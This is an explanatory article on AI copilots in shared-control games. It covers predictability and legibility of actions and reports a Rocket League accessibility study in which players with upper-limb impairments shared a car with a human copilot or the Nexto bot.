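# Predictable and Legible AI Copilots in Shared-Control Games

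## What is a shared-control game, and what makes a partner's action predictable or legible?

A shared-control game is a video game in which two or more actors operate the same character or vehicle at the same time. They may press different buttons or the same ones. Either way, the game receives a single stream of input, as though from one player. The main player is the pilot, and the partner, who may be a person or a computer program, is the copilot.

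Disability is one important reason people share controls. To use a standard gamepad, players keep a thumb on each of two analog sticks and reach up to eight buttons on the face and four more at the back, often pressing several at once. Players who cannot manage this may move commands to easier buttons or buy a controller with a different layout, but they still have to give the same number of commands. A copilot takes over some of those commands. *Game Accessibility Through Shared Control for People With Upper-Limb Impairments* (Mascetti, Manzoni and colleagues, 2026) calls shared control "human cooperation" when the copilot is a person and "partial automation" when it is software. In the study, thirteen people played the car-football game Rocket League with a copilot.

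Xbox and PlayStation 5 already let two people share control of a game. Xbox Controller Assist, also called Copilot, links two controllers so that the console treats them as one. Xbox's *Gaming that is accessible for all* specifies that "both controllers have full control" once linked. SlashGear's *This Strange Xbox Feature Lets You Use Two Controllers As One* gives the example of a parent helping a child through a difficult level without either of them handing over the controller. PlayStation's *How to use a second controller for assistance on PS5 consoles* describes an equivalent feature. Since both players can press every button, they usually agree before the game starts on who will do what.

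Partial automation is probably most familiar from the kart-racing game Mario Kart 8 Deluxe (Nintendo, 2017), which has a feature called Smart Steering meant to keep newcomers on the track. The player still drives. According to Nintendo Life's *Mario Kart 8 Deluxe Smart Steering Guide*, the program redirects the kart only when it is in danger of going off course, and a light on an antenna at the back of the kart flashes yellow when the program intervenes. A separate option holds the accelerator down throughout the race.

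Even modest helpers like these can confuse players. After the release of Mario Kart World, a later game in the series, players asked Nintendo's Japanese support service why their karts were moving on their own. Nintendo Life (2025) reported that the company listed steering assistance, automatic acceleration and tilt controls as possible causes. Nintendo gave no figures, so this is only an anecdote, but it shows how a player can be unable to tell what moved the kart or why.

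### Four ways in which shared control varies

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Cimolino and Graham (2022) say that shared control requires both actors to operate the system directly, in real time and through a common interface. A map application that suggests a destination to a driver does not share control, because it does not operate the car. They use the term only for a human paired with an AI, whereas Mascetti and colleagues also apply it to human copilots. The wider usage is more useful for games because it allows a comparison between a person and a program in the same role.

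Cimolino and Graham examined 55 systems. Eight were games, and the rest came from driving, surgery, wheelchairs, remotely operated robots and creative tools. They classified each system along four dimensions.

**AI role** concerns who does which task, and when. A *supportive* AI helps with tasks the person is already performing. The role is *delegated* if the person can also hand tasks over to the AI, *cooptable* if the person can take tasks away from it, and *reciprocal* if both are possible. A *complementary* AI performs tasks the person never does. The AI is complementary in Alienated, a one-button version of the arcade game Space Invaders, where the program fires the lasers and the player's only button reverses the ship's direction.

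**Supervision** describes whether the AI corrects the human, the human corrects the AI, each corrects the other, or neither does. In Mario Kart 8 Deluxe, the AI supervises the player by steering when the player is about to drive off the course.

**Influence** describes whether either actor chooses its actions in response to the other's. In Gekku Aim, a game for children with cerebral palsy who have difficulty aiming, when the player fires near an opponent, the program directs the shot at the opponent closest to where the player was pointing. Cimolino and Graham call this *interpreted* influence, because the AI's action depends on the human's. In *guided* influence, the human responds to what the AI does, such as a push felt through the controls. Influence is *codependent* if each actor responds to the other and *independent* if neither does.

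**Mediation** is how the system turns two sets of commands into one. It may *combine* them or *select* one and discard the other. A clone of the arcade game Missile Command normally combines the player's shooting with the program's aiming, but when the player takes over the aiming, it selects the player's aim and discards the program's.

The rule for combining the partners' inputs is called a merging policy. Mascetti and colleagues used two. Where both partners could steer, accelerate or brake, the software averaged their inputs, so full left from one and full right from the other sent the car straight ahead. For jumping, boosting and handbraking, a press from either partner was enough. A pilot can therefore reduce the effect of a copilot's steering but can't stop it from making the car jump.

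Partners can avoid such conflicts through partitioned control, in which each has sole control of different inputs. Mascetti and colleagues write that the earlier classification leaves this case out. That seems too harsh, because the complementary role covers an AI with tasks entirely its own, and Alienated divides its controls this way. But they are right that the arrangement deserves attention, since people who play together commonly choose it.

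### The controls of Rocket League

Rocket League is a kind of football played with cars. Each player drives a car and tries to knock a ball, roughly three times as tall as the car, into the opposing goal. A match lasts five minutes, and knowing six actions is enough to follow it.

| Action | Default Xbox control | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Left stick | Turns the car left or right |
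| Accelerating | Right trigger | Drives the car forward |
| Braking | Left trigger | Slows the car, and also reverses it |
| Jumping | A button | Lifts the car to reach a high ball, gain speed or rotate quickly in mid-air |
| Boosting | B button | Gives a short burst of acceleration and burns boost fuel |
| Handbraking | X button | Allows a tight turn |

Boost fuel is limited. A car refuels by driving over charging pads at fixed places around the arena, and each pad stops working for a while after a car uses it. A good player therefore sometimes has reason to drive away from the ball to refuel. A new player who knows only that the ball belongs in the goal may not understand why.

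### Predictability and legibility

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued that predictability and legibility are different properties that often contradict each other, because they rest on inferences that run in opposite directions. Roboticists had treated the two as much the same, as people do in everyday speech, on the assumption that a robot that moves as people expect also makes its intentions clear.

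Motion is predictable when it matches what an observer would expect, given the goal. It is legible when it lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) illustrates the two kinds of inference with a person making coffee. If we know that someone wants coffee, we expect them to pour beans into the grinder, which is an inference from goal to action. If we see someone pour beans into the grinder, we conclude that they want coffee, which is an inference from action to goal.

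The same difference appears in handwriting. People who write a diary for themselves use their usual scrawl, which is predictable because their friends would expect it. When they write for someone else to read, they form the letters more carefully, which makes the writing legible.

Predictability and legibility coincide when only one goal could explain the motion. If a robot's hand reaches straight for the only cup on a table, the movement is what anyone would expect, and it also reveals the goal. When there is a second cup beside the first, a straight reach is still the expected movement towards either cup, but for much of its course it could be heading for either one. If the hand swings out to one side, away from the wrong cup, an observer can tell early which cup it is reaching for, though the path is longer and looks a little odd. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with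 Diffusion Models* (2025) draws the same contrast between an efficient straight line and an early curve. Legible motion can also be unpredictable. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that a robot whose destination is obvious may still violate expectations on the way there, through jitter or an abrupt change of plan.

A boost in Rocket League is a single button press, so an observer has less to interpret than when watching an arm move, but the definitions can be adapted. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) treats a robot's action as legible when a user pursuing one goal would be much more likely to choose it than a user pursuing the goal most easily confused with the first. An observer learns almost nothing from an action that suits both goals about equally well.

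Suppose a pilot steers and a software copilot controls the boost. The ball is some way ahead, with a charging pad almost directly in front of it, and an opponent is also racing for the ball. The copilot boosts. This is predictable, because a pilot who already knows that the copilot is playing for the ball would expect it to boost in a race. But it is not legible, because a pilot who doesn't know the goal can infer little from a boost that would also help reach the pad.

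Now suppose the pad is behind the car, the ball is within a few metres of the bumper, and the tank is almost empty. The copilot boosts exactly as before. The pad can hardly be the goal, so the boost points clearly to the ball and is legible. But it is no longer predictable, because a pilot who already knew the ball was the goal would have expected the car to roll the last few metres to save fuel.

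Predictability in this technical sense assumes that the observer knows the goal. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, a 2025 paper on how people supervise robots, points out that planning software typically produces short, efficient paths, which look natural to people who know where the robot is going but may confuse everyone else. Players who complain that a copilot is unpredictable may therefore know its goal and find its methods strange, or they may not know its goal at all. In one match that Mascetti and colleagues recorded, the copilot steered away from the ball as the fuel ran down, and the player could not understand why. It was heading for a charging pad, and anyone who knew that the goal was fuel would have foreseen the turn.

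That player could have read the goal from the turn itself only if fuel was among the goals that came to mind. The observer Dragan and Srinivasa describe chooses among a set of possible goals, and a beginner's set may contain only the ball. Legibility therefore depends partly on what the observer knows, and a swerve that is clear to an expert may baffle a novice.

Explaining an action afterward is different from signaling it in advance. In the same study, a human copilot pulled the handbrake to tighten a turn, then told the pilot he had done so to turn around faster. The pilot was content with this explanation. It came too late to help with steering through that turn, but it could teach a rule that would make the next use of the handbrake less surprising. The yellow light in Mario Kart falls between the two, because it shows the player that the program is steering while it does so but gives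 no warning beforehand.

### Two players in one body

When two teammates each drive their own car, one player's rash boost moves only that player's car. The other may have to change plans, but their steering works as before. When they share a car, one player's boost changes the effect of the other's steering. A push of the stick that would have turned the car to meet the ball now swings it wide, because the car covers more ground while it turns. A jump disrupts steering even more, because it lifts the wheels off the ground.

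Mascetti and colleagues observed a player who was reversing towards a ball behind the car when the copilot jumped, because turning around is easier in the air. The player did not understand why the copilot jumped, and the car landed facing the wrong way. Reversing and jumping to turn around were both reasonable ways to reach the ball, but they did not work together.

Partitioned control does not solve this problem. It gives each partner different inputs, but steering and boosting still affect the same car, so they are less independent than moving and shooting in Alienated. Cimolino and Graham observe that the ship's movement in that game does not affect its shooting, so the program can decide when to fire without regard to the player's commands.

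Sharing a body also makes it harder for one partner to infer the other's goal from how the body moves. When someone watches a robot reach for a cup, all the motion they see is the robot's. The pilot of a shared car causes some of the car's motion, so they have to account for their own input before they can learn anything about the copilot from the rest, and they have to do this while steering.

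## What happened when people shared a Rocket League car with an AI copilot?

Someone who relies on a friend to handle some of the controls can play only when the friend is free. For *Shared Control for Game Accessibility*, Ahmetovic, Manzoni and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people with experience of shared control in accessible gaming. They called it essential for games they could not otherwise play, but saw the need for a human helper as its main weakness. They liked the idea of software replacing the helper, though none had tried it.

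The EQUIS laboratory at Queen's University in Canada ran a trial with six players, and the AI partner confused some of them, according to the lab's *Improving Accessibility through Partial Automation*. Mascetti and colleagues had the same people play with both kinds of copilot, and they used a commercial game, whereas earlier experiments used games that researchers had built for the purpose.

### The players and the matches

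The researchers found their 13 participants, eight men and five women, through associations for people with motor impairments in Milan and Monza. Eight were aged 19 to 28, and the oldest was at least 66. Seven had muscular dystrophy. The others included people with tetraplegia or spinal muscular atrophy, and a woman who had lost her hands and legs. All of them played video games every week, most often on a phone, but only five had played Rocket League. Three belonged to a group that met weekly to play with human copilots. The researchers label the participants P1 to P13.

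Each visit took about an hour. After watching a video about the game, participants decided whether they, the copilot or both would control each of the six actions. They tried out the arrangement with the study's supervisor as copilot and adjusted it until it suited them, then kept it fixed. They then played two matches of about five minutes each against a single opponent run by the game, one with a human copilot and one with a software copilot. The researchers varied which copilot came first so that practice from the first match wouldn't favor either one.

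The human copilot was the supervisor, a doctoral student and co-author of the study with moderate Rocket League experience. The software copilot was Nexto, an existing bot trained to play at a superhuman level. Action masking discarded Nexto's outputs for whatever the pilot controlled. Pilots could talk to the human copilot but not to the software.

The team recorded the screen and the sound in the room, then added a display of the buttons each partner was pressing. Participants thought aloud as they played, filled in two questionnaires after each match and gave an interview of about ten minutes at the end. Four researchers studied this material using reflexive thematic analysis, in which analysts label passages in recordings and transcripts and gradually group the labels into themes. One researcher coded each participant's material and a second reviewed it. The method is good for identifying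 what kinds of trouble arise and how players understand them, but it doesn't measure how often they arise.

### Who controlled what

Most pilots kept the steering and the accelerator and gave the copilot the actions that come as sudden presses.

| Action | Pilot alone | Shared | Copilot alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Accelerating | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Braking | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Jumping | 2 | 2 | 9 |
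| Boosting | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Handbraking | 2 | 0 | 11 |

Ten of the thirteen participants chose partitioned control, with no overlap. The exceptions were P1 and P5, who shared jumping with the copilot, and P3, who shared steering. P6 and P9 kept only the steering, while P12 and P13 let the copilot steer and controlled the boost themselves.

People who had more difficulty playing games tended to hand over more actions, and people used to playing on consoles or PCs kept at least three actions for themselves. Some players chose before they understood what they were giving away. P5 said afterward that he had underestimated boosting and would take it himself next time. P1 wanted sole control of jumping because he thought the copilot used it badly. Seven participants were content with the division they had chosen.

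### What the players thought of each copilot

Everyone who started the first match in earnest finished both matches. This is significant because seven participants said they could not have played at all without a copilot. P11 had tried Rocket League on his own and failed. The remaining six participants thought they could have managed alone, but with more difficulty or less success.

Seven participants preferred the human copilot and five preferred the software. The study lists P9 on neither side. Those who favored the human often said that playing with a person felt more natural, and they valued agreeing on tactics or asking for a boost. P3 thought the human was better at correcting her steering. P8 could not work out the logic of the software's jumps, so she found it hard to coordinate with them. All three members of the weekly gaming group chose the human, as one might expect of people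 already used to playing with other people.

Players who favored the software mentioned independence first. P2, P6 and P7 liked being able to play without asking anyone for help. P1, P2 and P6 also felt that the software supported them more, even though the division of controls was the same in both matches. For P1, this may be because the software in effect took over jumping, which he shared with both copilots. In the match with the human copilot, he jumped 22 times and the copilot 13 times. With the software, he jumped only 4 times and the copilot 72 times.

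P1 and P2 also found the software *more* predictable than the human. P2 disliked the way the human supported him and had less trouble with the software, because he could tell which jobs were his and which were the program's. The same program baffled P8. Predictability depends on what an observer expects, so one copilot could be easy for some pilots to predict and hard for others. P2 had played Rocket League before, and P1, who hadn't, adapted quickly, which Mascetti and colleagues connect with experience of similar games. However, two people are not enough to establish that experience made the difference, and P5, who also knew the game and adapted quickly, still preferred the human.

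Ten of the thirteen participants said they would keep using the software copilot if they had it at home, including five who had preferred the human. The exceptions were P5, P9 and P10. P9 thought it might be useful, but not for the card games and chess he usually played. The interview asked which copilot people preferred when both were available, but for the five who preferred the human, the software may be the only copilot available at home on most evenings.

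### When the partners worked together and when they didn't

Pilots often coordinated well with either copilot. The human copilot used the boost and handbrake to support the pilot's steering and timed several jumps that led to goals. The software copilot also jumped and boosted at good moments, and sometimes slowed the car so the pilot could hit the ball accurately.

Mascetti and colleagues distinguish between a copilot that adds to the pilot's actions and one that corrects them. When P3 turned too far, her human copilot steered the other way, and when she failed to accelerate at kick-off, he boosted to get the car moving. The software copilot seemed to make corrections too. P4 was pleased that it braked gently whenever he was going too fast. But the researchers had set it up to choose its actions independently of the pilot's commands, so it was probably braking as it would have at that speed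 whatever the pilot did. The braking still helped P4, but it would have done so only as long as the bot's choice of speed suited him.

Coordination failed in three ways, and the differences bear on what a remedy would have to do.

The software copilot sometimes surprised pilots by boosting or jumping when they had no reason to expect it. One such jump interrupted P10 while he was reversing towards the ball. The researchers noticed this confusion especially often with the software, and P3 sometimes stopped playing for a while when it happened. The human copilot also surprised pilots, but the partners could at least talk about it.

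At other times, pilots could not tell what the copilot was trying to do, as P12 and P13 found after letting it steer. They struggled to adapt to its route, as when it turned P12 away from the ball to refuel, and they could not influence where it went. P12's problem was the copilot's legibility, whereas P10 had trouble mainly with its predictability.

Bad timing and imprecise control could also spoil a move that both partners understood. Even the human copilot once jumped too late for P3's approach and missed the goal. Both partners knew the plan, so making the copilot's intentions clearer would not have saved the shot.

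Players also lost track of who had done what. P5, for instance, took credit for a jump that the software had made. A player who misjudges who caused an action can draw the wrong lesson from it, even when the action works.

### The scores show no loss of performance

The study does not show that people played worse with the copilot, even if its behavior confused them. The researchers measured performance by goal difference, the pilot's goals minus the opponent's. They measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate the demands of a task from 0 to 100, and experience with four parts of the Player Experience of Needs Satisfaction questionnaire, scored from 1 to 7.

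| Average result | Human copilot | Software copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal difference | −0.38 | 0.08 |
| Total workload (lower is better) | 45.06 | 48.28 |
| Mental demand | 45.00 | 53.46 |
| Effort | 53.85 | 48.08 |
| Frustration | 36.15 | 34.23 |
| Competence | 4.05 | 3.72 |
| Autonomy | 4.56 | 4.69 |
| Presence and immersion | 3.92 | 4.15 |
| Intuitive controls | 6.46 | 6.44 |

The researchers compared each participant's two results using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and found no statistically significant difference on any measure. The largest difference was in mental demand, which was about eight points higher with the software. This would be expected if pilots had to puzzle over its actions, but individual ratings varied so widely that the difference could easily be due to chance. The difference in total workload is even less reliable, because its direction depends on how the six workload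 ratings are combined. Their plain average is slightly lower with the software, at 47.2 against 48.1.

The individual scores are more informative than the averages. Seven participants had a better goal difference with the software and six with the human. P10, whom the jump had confused, won by four goals with the human copilot and lost by one with the software. P12 could not understand why the software steered where it did, yet she won by two goals with it after losing by one with the human. P2 found the software much easier to play with but did one goal worse with it. At least over five minutes, being more comfortable with a copilot evidently did not mean scoring better with it.

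These results don't prove that the copilots were equally good. Based on the individual scores, the software was better by an average of about half a goal, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from about 1.3 goals worse to 2.2 goals better. Either extreme would be a big difference in a five-minute match.

The copilots also differed in more than their predictability. The software was a far stronger player than the human and had direct access to the state of the game. Confusion may have reduced the team's scoring while the bot's skill made up for it. A fair test would need a second bot of equal skill whose actions were easier to follow, but the study had only one bot. Confusion was evident in the recordings and in the players' own descriptions, but how much it hurts a team's performance remains unknown.

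### Weaknesses of the comparison

Before recruiting, Mascetti and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 17 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a large difference between the copilots. Sixteen people volunteered. The researchers excluded two whose disabilities did not affect their upper limbs, and another developed motion sickness soon after starting. With the remaining 13, the chance of detecting a large difference fell to just over 68%. Given how much the scores varied, a large difference here means something like 2.3 goals a match. The study had little chance of detecting a difference of half a goal.

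Using only one human copilot is at least as serious a problem. The results compare Nexto with one doctoral student, and participants might have had different preferences with a more expert or less patient helper. The student may also have improved as a copilot during the study. He was a stranger to all the participants, whereas people who share controls at home usually know their copilot, so the study may understate how well human pairs can work together.

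The human copilot also supervised the sessions, so participants may have been reluctant to tell the research team that they preferred a program to him. Five still said they did, and P2 was blunt about it. Four researchers coded the recordings and the study has four authors, so he presumably helped judge how well he had coordinated with the pilots. The interviews and button logs offer some protection against bias, but an outside copilot and coders with no stake in either partner would have been better.

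The preparation also favored the human copilot. Participants tested their controls with him before the matches but had no such trial with the software, so its jumps may have surprised them partly because they hadn't played with it before. However, pilots also had some human help in the software matches. They asked the supervisor which goal to aim at or where the ball had gone, and he answered.

The questionnaires also didn't measure relatedness, a player's sense of connection with others. The researchers left that part out because earlier work had criticized it and they considered it mainly relevant to multiplayer games. But several participants valued the human copilot for his companionship, so the questionnaires probably missed one of his main advantages.

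The sessions were also short. Eight of the thirteen participants had never played Rocket League, and they had about ten minutes of competitive play to learn the game, their controls and two copilots. Mascetti and colleagues report a strong learning effect between the first match and the second, although the average goal difference rose only from −0.31 to 0.00, which was not statistically significant. They propose a longer study to follow players as they become familiar with the game and the copilot. If the confusion fades after a few evenings, a tutorial might be enough, but if it persists among people who know the game well, the copilot itself has to change.

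### What the researchers recommend

From the matches and interviews, Mascetti and colleagues draw five recommendations for future software copilots:

1. The copilot should adapt to the pilot's style of play. Designers could offer several trained bots to choose from, or build one that adjusts as it plays.
2. The level of support should be adjustable, either by the player or automatically. This includes how skillfully the copilot plays.
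3. Pilot and copilot should be able to talk about the game, for example to explain a rule, point something out, agree on a plan or request an action.
4. The copilot should also communicate without words, perhaps by drawing a box around an object on the screen.
5. The system should show in real time which actions the copilot is performing and why.

Each of these features responds to a complaint or wish that participants expressed, so each is worth trying. But the study doesn't show whether they work, because nobody in it played with a copilot that had any of them. For example, a weaker bot might have made more sense to P8, but P1 and P2 liked the software partly because it played better than the human. Weakening it for everyone would have removed something they valued, which is presumably why the researchers ask for a skill setting that players can change.

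One of the team has since begun work on the fifth recommendation. Manzoni (2026), in *A Formative Methodology To Elicit Feedback Preferences for Partial Automation in Video Games*, asked three people with upper-limb impairments what feedback they would want about a software agent's actions while they played the shooting game The Ultimate Doom. Manzoni was testing whether the method worked before running a larger study. The method got the players to think about when they needed feedback and what form it should take, but three people are too few to settle which signals a copilot should use.

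## Why do a skilled bot's boosts and jumps puzzle the person steering?

The software copilot runs on Nexto, a bot built to drive a whole car by itself. Mascetti and colleagues adapted it by discarding its outputs for the controls assigned to the human. Nexto therefore still computed its actions as though it were driving alone, but the car carried out only some of them.

### From the game's memory to the car

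The researchers wrote a program called GamePals to join the two partners' inputs. With Nexto as the copilot, it repeats the same steps throughout a match:

1. A plugin reads the state of the match directly from Rocket League's memory, 120 times a second. The data include the position, rotation and speed of the ball and both cars, the fuel left in each tank, and which charging pads are ready for use.
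2. Several times a second, GamePals passes this information to Nexto, a neural network that computes eight outputs. These are throttle, steering, jump, boost, handbrake and three rotations for when the car is in the air: pitch (nose up or down), yaw (nose left or right) and roll (tipping sideways).
3. Action masking discards the outputs for any action that the pilot alone controls.
4. GamePals merges the remaining outputs with the pilot's inputs.
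5. A virtual controller, which the game cannot distinguish from a real Xbox gamepad, delivers the result. GamePals hides the pilot's physical controller from the game so that no press arrives twice.

GamePals merges the pilot's presses with Nexto's commands after Nexto has chosen what to do. It can also pass the presses to the bot, but the researchers did not use that option. In Cimolino and Graham's terms, the copilot's influence was independent, and neither partner supervised the other.

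Three of the eight games in their survey combine a complementary AI with the same lack of influence and supervision. One is Zac - O Esquilo, in which an algorithm picks the direction of movement and the player uses a single button to choose when to move. This job is much easier to divide than driving a car that can also fly. With only the timing to decide, the player has little need to know how the algorithm picks the direction.

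### How the merging rules work

GamePals represents steering as a number from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right). When both partners steer, the car receives the average, (pilot + copilot) / 2. Shared accelerating and braking work the same way.

| Pilot's steering | Copilot's steering | What the car receives |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 0 |
| +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| +1 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| +0.4 | −1 | −0.3 |

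In the second row, the copilot leaves the steering centered, which reduces the pilot's full turn to half a turn, so the car turns sharply only when both partners agree. In the last row, the car goes left although the pilot is pushing right. These results assume that the software averaged the two inputs, as the study's technical appendix specifies. Elsewhere, Mascetti and colleagues describe opposing inputs as adding up, which also gives zero in the first row but would give a full turn in the second. Only P3 shared the steering, so the difference affects only her.

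Shared jumps, boosts and handbrakes follow a logical "or", so a press from either partner triggers them. Letting go of the button has no effect while the other partner is holding it.

This rule has an awkward side effect for P1 and P5, who shared the jump button. A Rocket League car can jump a second time shortly after leaving the ground. The second press lifts the car a little higher if the stick is centered, but flips the car in the stick's direction if it is tilted. Suppose the pilot jumps for a high ball while steering left, and the copilot presses jump a moment later. The game receives two presses and flips the car to the left, though the pilot only wanted to rise. If the pilot is still holding the button when the copilot presses it, the game receives one long press and the copilot's jump does not happen. These are hypothetical cases that follow from the rule, not incidents from the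 matches.

The ten players who chose partitioned control shared no actions with the copilot, so there were no inputs to merge. Partitioning protected the pilot's steering from interference, but the pilot could not cancel, delay or even dilute a jump that belonged to the copilot, whereas P3 could dilute a turn. GamePals could have applied a different rule, such as giving the pilot priority when the partners conflict, but that would help only with shared actions, because a pilot who has handed over the jump button has no input that could override the copilot's jump.

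### Nexto learned to win

Nexto's developers trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and gradually does more of whatever earns a reward. Rolv-Arild explains on the bot's project page, *Necto*, that the team defined the rewards and collected experience by running several games at once, far faster than real time. PC Gamer's *Uh oh, people are now using AI to cheat in Rocket League* gives the example of rewarding a bot when the ball moves closer to the opponent's goal. According to *Gamers are using AI to cheat in Rocket League*, Nexto's reward took into account the car's speed, its distance from the ball and where it touched the ball.

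A bot can do well by all of these measures without anyone understanding what it is doing. Mascetti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train the bot to make its actions interpretable to other players. If two ways of reaching the ball are equally fast, such a reward doesn't favor the one a beginner could follow more easily, and if the stranger way is slightly faster, training favors it.

Beginners see jumping as a way to reach a ball in the air. Skilled players also flip the car to gain speed without using fuel, and jump to change direction quickly. Mascetti and colleagues trace much of the confusion to Nexto's frequent use of jumps for these purposes. A pilot who sees the car jump with no high ball nearby may look for a reason near the ball, when the bot jumped only to get somewhere sooner.

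Nexto's training also gave it little reason to develop human habits. On the project page, Rolv-Arild says the bot could in theory learn by playing against people, but the developers would need hundreds of people playing at once to match the rate at which bots generate games against each other. Nexto did learn to play in teams of two and three, but each teammate had its own car, so team play did not prepare it to share a car with a partner who steers.

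Some of what puzzled the participants may simply have been good Rocket League, since expert humans also flip for speed and break off an attack to refuel. A human expert playing at full strength might have puzzled them just as much. The study cannot separate the effect of the bot's skill from that of any unhuman habits, because its only human copilot was a moderate player who adapted to his partners. Testing a bot with more human habits would help to settle the question. *Ripple*, by the same developer, Rolv, describes a later bot that first learns to imitate human play and only then trains to win, though it could lose some of what it learned from humans in the second stage.

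Nexto is far more skilled than it needs to be to baffle a novice, but some human players can match it. Mascetti and colleagues call its level superhuman, while Rolv-Arild, one of its developers, puts it at about the rank of Grand Champion 1. In one-against-one matches, that means the top 0.12% of players, or roughly one in 800. The team said it wanted a version that could beat professionals, but it abandoned Nexto's successor for lack of improvement.

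That rank also applies to Nexto when it controls the whole car. Paired with the study's pilots, it roughly broke even against the game's own bot, which a Grand Champion would normally beat easily. Inexperienced steering probably accounts for much of the shortfall, but a bot's skill at driving a car also doesn't fully carry over to operating three of its buttons.

### The bot has information that the pilot lacks

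A pilot sees what the camera shows, while Nexto receives the exact position and speed of the ball and both cars, wherever they are in the arena, and the state of every boost pad. It also receives whether the car has already jumped, which a beginner might have to remember.

This difference surprised pilots in the matches of P6, P8 and P13, when Nexto jumped to hit a ball outside the camera's view. The pilots had no way of connecting the jump with the ball at that moment. Even an expert in Rocket League tactics could not have explained the jump without knowing the ball was there.

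The human copilot saw the same screen as the pilot. When he jumped, the pilot could in principle see why, and when he noticed something the pilot had missed, he could point it out. His narrower view of the match made him easier to follow, though it may also have made him a weaker player.

Restricting the bot to what is on the screen would remove this source of surprise, but the bot would miss more balls. Nexto would still jump for speed, and those jumps can be just as puzzling when everything relevant is visible.

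### The car may carry out only half of a maneuver

At each decision, Nexto's network picks the highest-scoring option from a fixed list of 90 combinations, each of which sets all eight outputs, such as "accelerate, steer left and boost". Action masking then splits up the chosen combination.

Consider a pilot with P10's division of controls, who has the steering, the accelerator and the brake, while the copilot has the jump, the boost and the handbrake. The car has just left the ground. Nexto chooses a flip to the left, but the pilot is steering right:

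| Control | Nexto's choice | What survives masking | Pilot's input | What the game receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Left | Nothing | Right | Right |
| Throttle | None | Nothing | Full | Full |
| Jump | Press | Press | None | Press |
| Boost | None | None | None | None |
| Handbrake | Press | Press | None | Press |

In a hypothetical example, the car flips to the right, a maneuver that neither Nexto nor the pilot chose. The pilot may not even know that flips exist. The example assumes that whoever steered also set the direction of a flip. The six actions that players divided do not include rotations in the air, but on a gamepad the stick that steers on the ground also turns the car in the air.

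The idea that masking caused confusion in this way is an inference from the published design, not a finding of the study. Mascetti and colleagues attribute the surprising jumps to the bot's advanced tactics, and they had no unmasked version of Nexto for comparison. But the inference is quite plausible, because Nexto learned the value of a jump from games in which the rest of the maneuver always followed. With masking, the bot still jumps, but the movement that made the jump worthwhile may not follow.

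Masking can even split a single output. Nexto has one throttle value, positive for accelerating and negative for braking or reversing, but the study treated accelerating and braking as separate actions. Four players (P1, P4, P8 and P13) kept the accelerator and gave the copilot the brake, so the software must have passed on Nexto's negative throttle values and discarded the positive ones. This seems to have suited P4, who liked how the copilot limited his speed, so part of the bot's driving can be useful without the rest.

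Nexto's code also feeds each combination it chooses back into the network as input for its next decision. Unless the researchers changed this, the bot's record of its last action would show a left flip when the car had flipped right. The car's updated position and rotation would be correct, but they would conflict with that record in a way that they rarely did in training.

The best example is the jump that interrupted P10 while he was reversing towards the ball. The researchers explain it as a way of turning the car around. Nexto may have been starting a half-flip, a standard expert technique for this situation. The driver jumps, presses jump again with the stick pulled back to begin a backflip, pushes the stick forward to stop the flip halfway, and rolls the car upright. The car lands facing the opposite way, ready to drive forward at the ball. Nexto may instead have been starting a simpler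 turn in the air, and the recording alone is not enough to tell which.

Either way, the copilot controlled only the jump, the boost and the handbrake, so the car could turn only if P10 moved the stick. To complete the maneuver, P10 would have had to recognize the jump as the beginning of a turn, know how to make the turn, and do it before the car landed. But P10 could see only a car rolling backward towards the ball, as intended, and then leaving the ground for no apparent reason.

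Nexto's choice didn't account for which controls it had and which P10 had. A human copilot with the same three buttons couldn't have turned the car either, but would have known that P10 had the stick, and could have not jumped or told P10 to turn.

The players' choices suggest that broken maneuvers were not their main complaint about the software. If broken maneuvers had been, players whose copilot could jump but not steer should have liked it least, yet all five who preferred the software were among the nine of thirteen with that arrangement. Three of the other four preferred the human, and P9 favored neither. P13, the only player whose copilot had sole control of both steering and jumping, also preferred the human. Thirteen players are too few to show that dividing the controls helped, and a player can be confused by a copilot and still prefer it. But broken maneuvers clearly did not spoil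 the game for most of the players who experienced them.

### Nexto responds to the car, not to its partner

Mascetti and colleagues found that the human copilot's actions were easier for participants to interpret and adapt to than Nexto's. They explain that his style was close to the participants' own and that he adjusted it to each of them during the match. Nexto's training had ended long before these matches, so it played the same way with P5, who knew the game, as with P9, who mostly played cards and chess.

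P3 noticed the difference and suggested a copilot that would learn from her usual mistakes and correct for them, as the human had done. Developers can train agents to suit human partners, but Nexto had no such training and did not change during the match.

When a pilot turned or boosted, Nexto's next decision took into account the resulting changes in the car's position, speed and fuel. But it had no way to use the pilot's inputs as evidence of what the pilot was trying to do. It would treat a pilot steering hard towards the ball much the same as a car that happened to be drifting that way.

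P12's match shows how this can go wrong even when masking leaves the copilot with most of the controls. P12 had never played Rocket League. She kept the jump and the boost, and gave Nexto the steering, accelerator, brake and handbrake. The researchers' recording shows which buttons each partner was pressing:

- The car drives forward with the ball not far ahead and slightly to the right. Nexto is accelerating and steering gently right. P12 is pressing nothing.
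- P12 presses boost. The car speeds up, the ball is now close, and Nexto is still steering slightly right.
- The fuel runs down. The car swings right, away from both the ball and the goal, and heads for a charging pad. P12 is still holding the boost button.

Nexto and P12 appeared to agree until the last moment. Nexto was steering towards the ball, and P12 added speed, as a sensible teammate would. Then the car turned away from the ball just before reaching it. P12 could see the ball, the car's new direction and the fuel gauge on the screen. But to understand the turn, she would have had to know that fuel was worth giving up the ball for, and that there was a pad in that direction. She also couldn't turn the car back.

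The bot was probably responding to the low fuel, as the researchers suggest. If so, P12's own boost helped cause the turn that confused her. When Nexto drives alone, it can coordinate burning fuel with collecting more because it decides when to do both. It might, for example, save its last fuel for a shot. Here P12 decided when to burn fuel and Nexto decided when to collect it. Her boost toward the ball emptied the tank, so the bot favored a charging pad over the ball. Holding the button longer would have been natural if she thought the bot was still heading for the ball, but it would have given the bot more reason to turn away.

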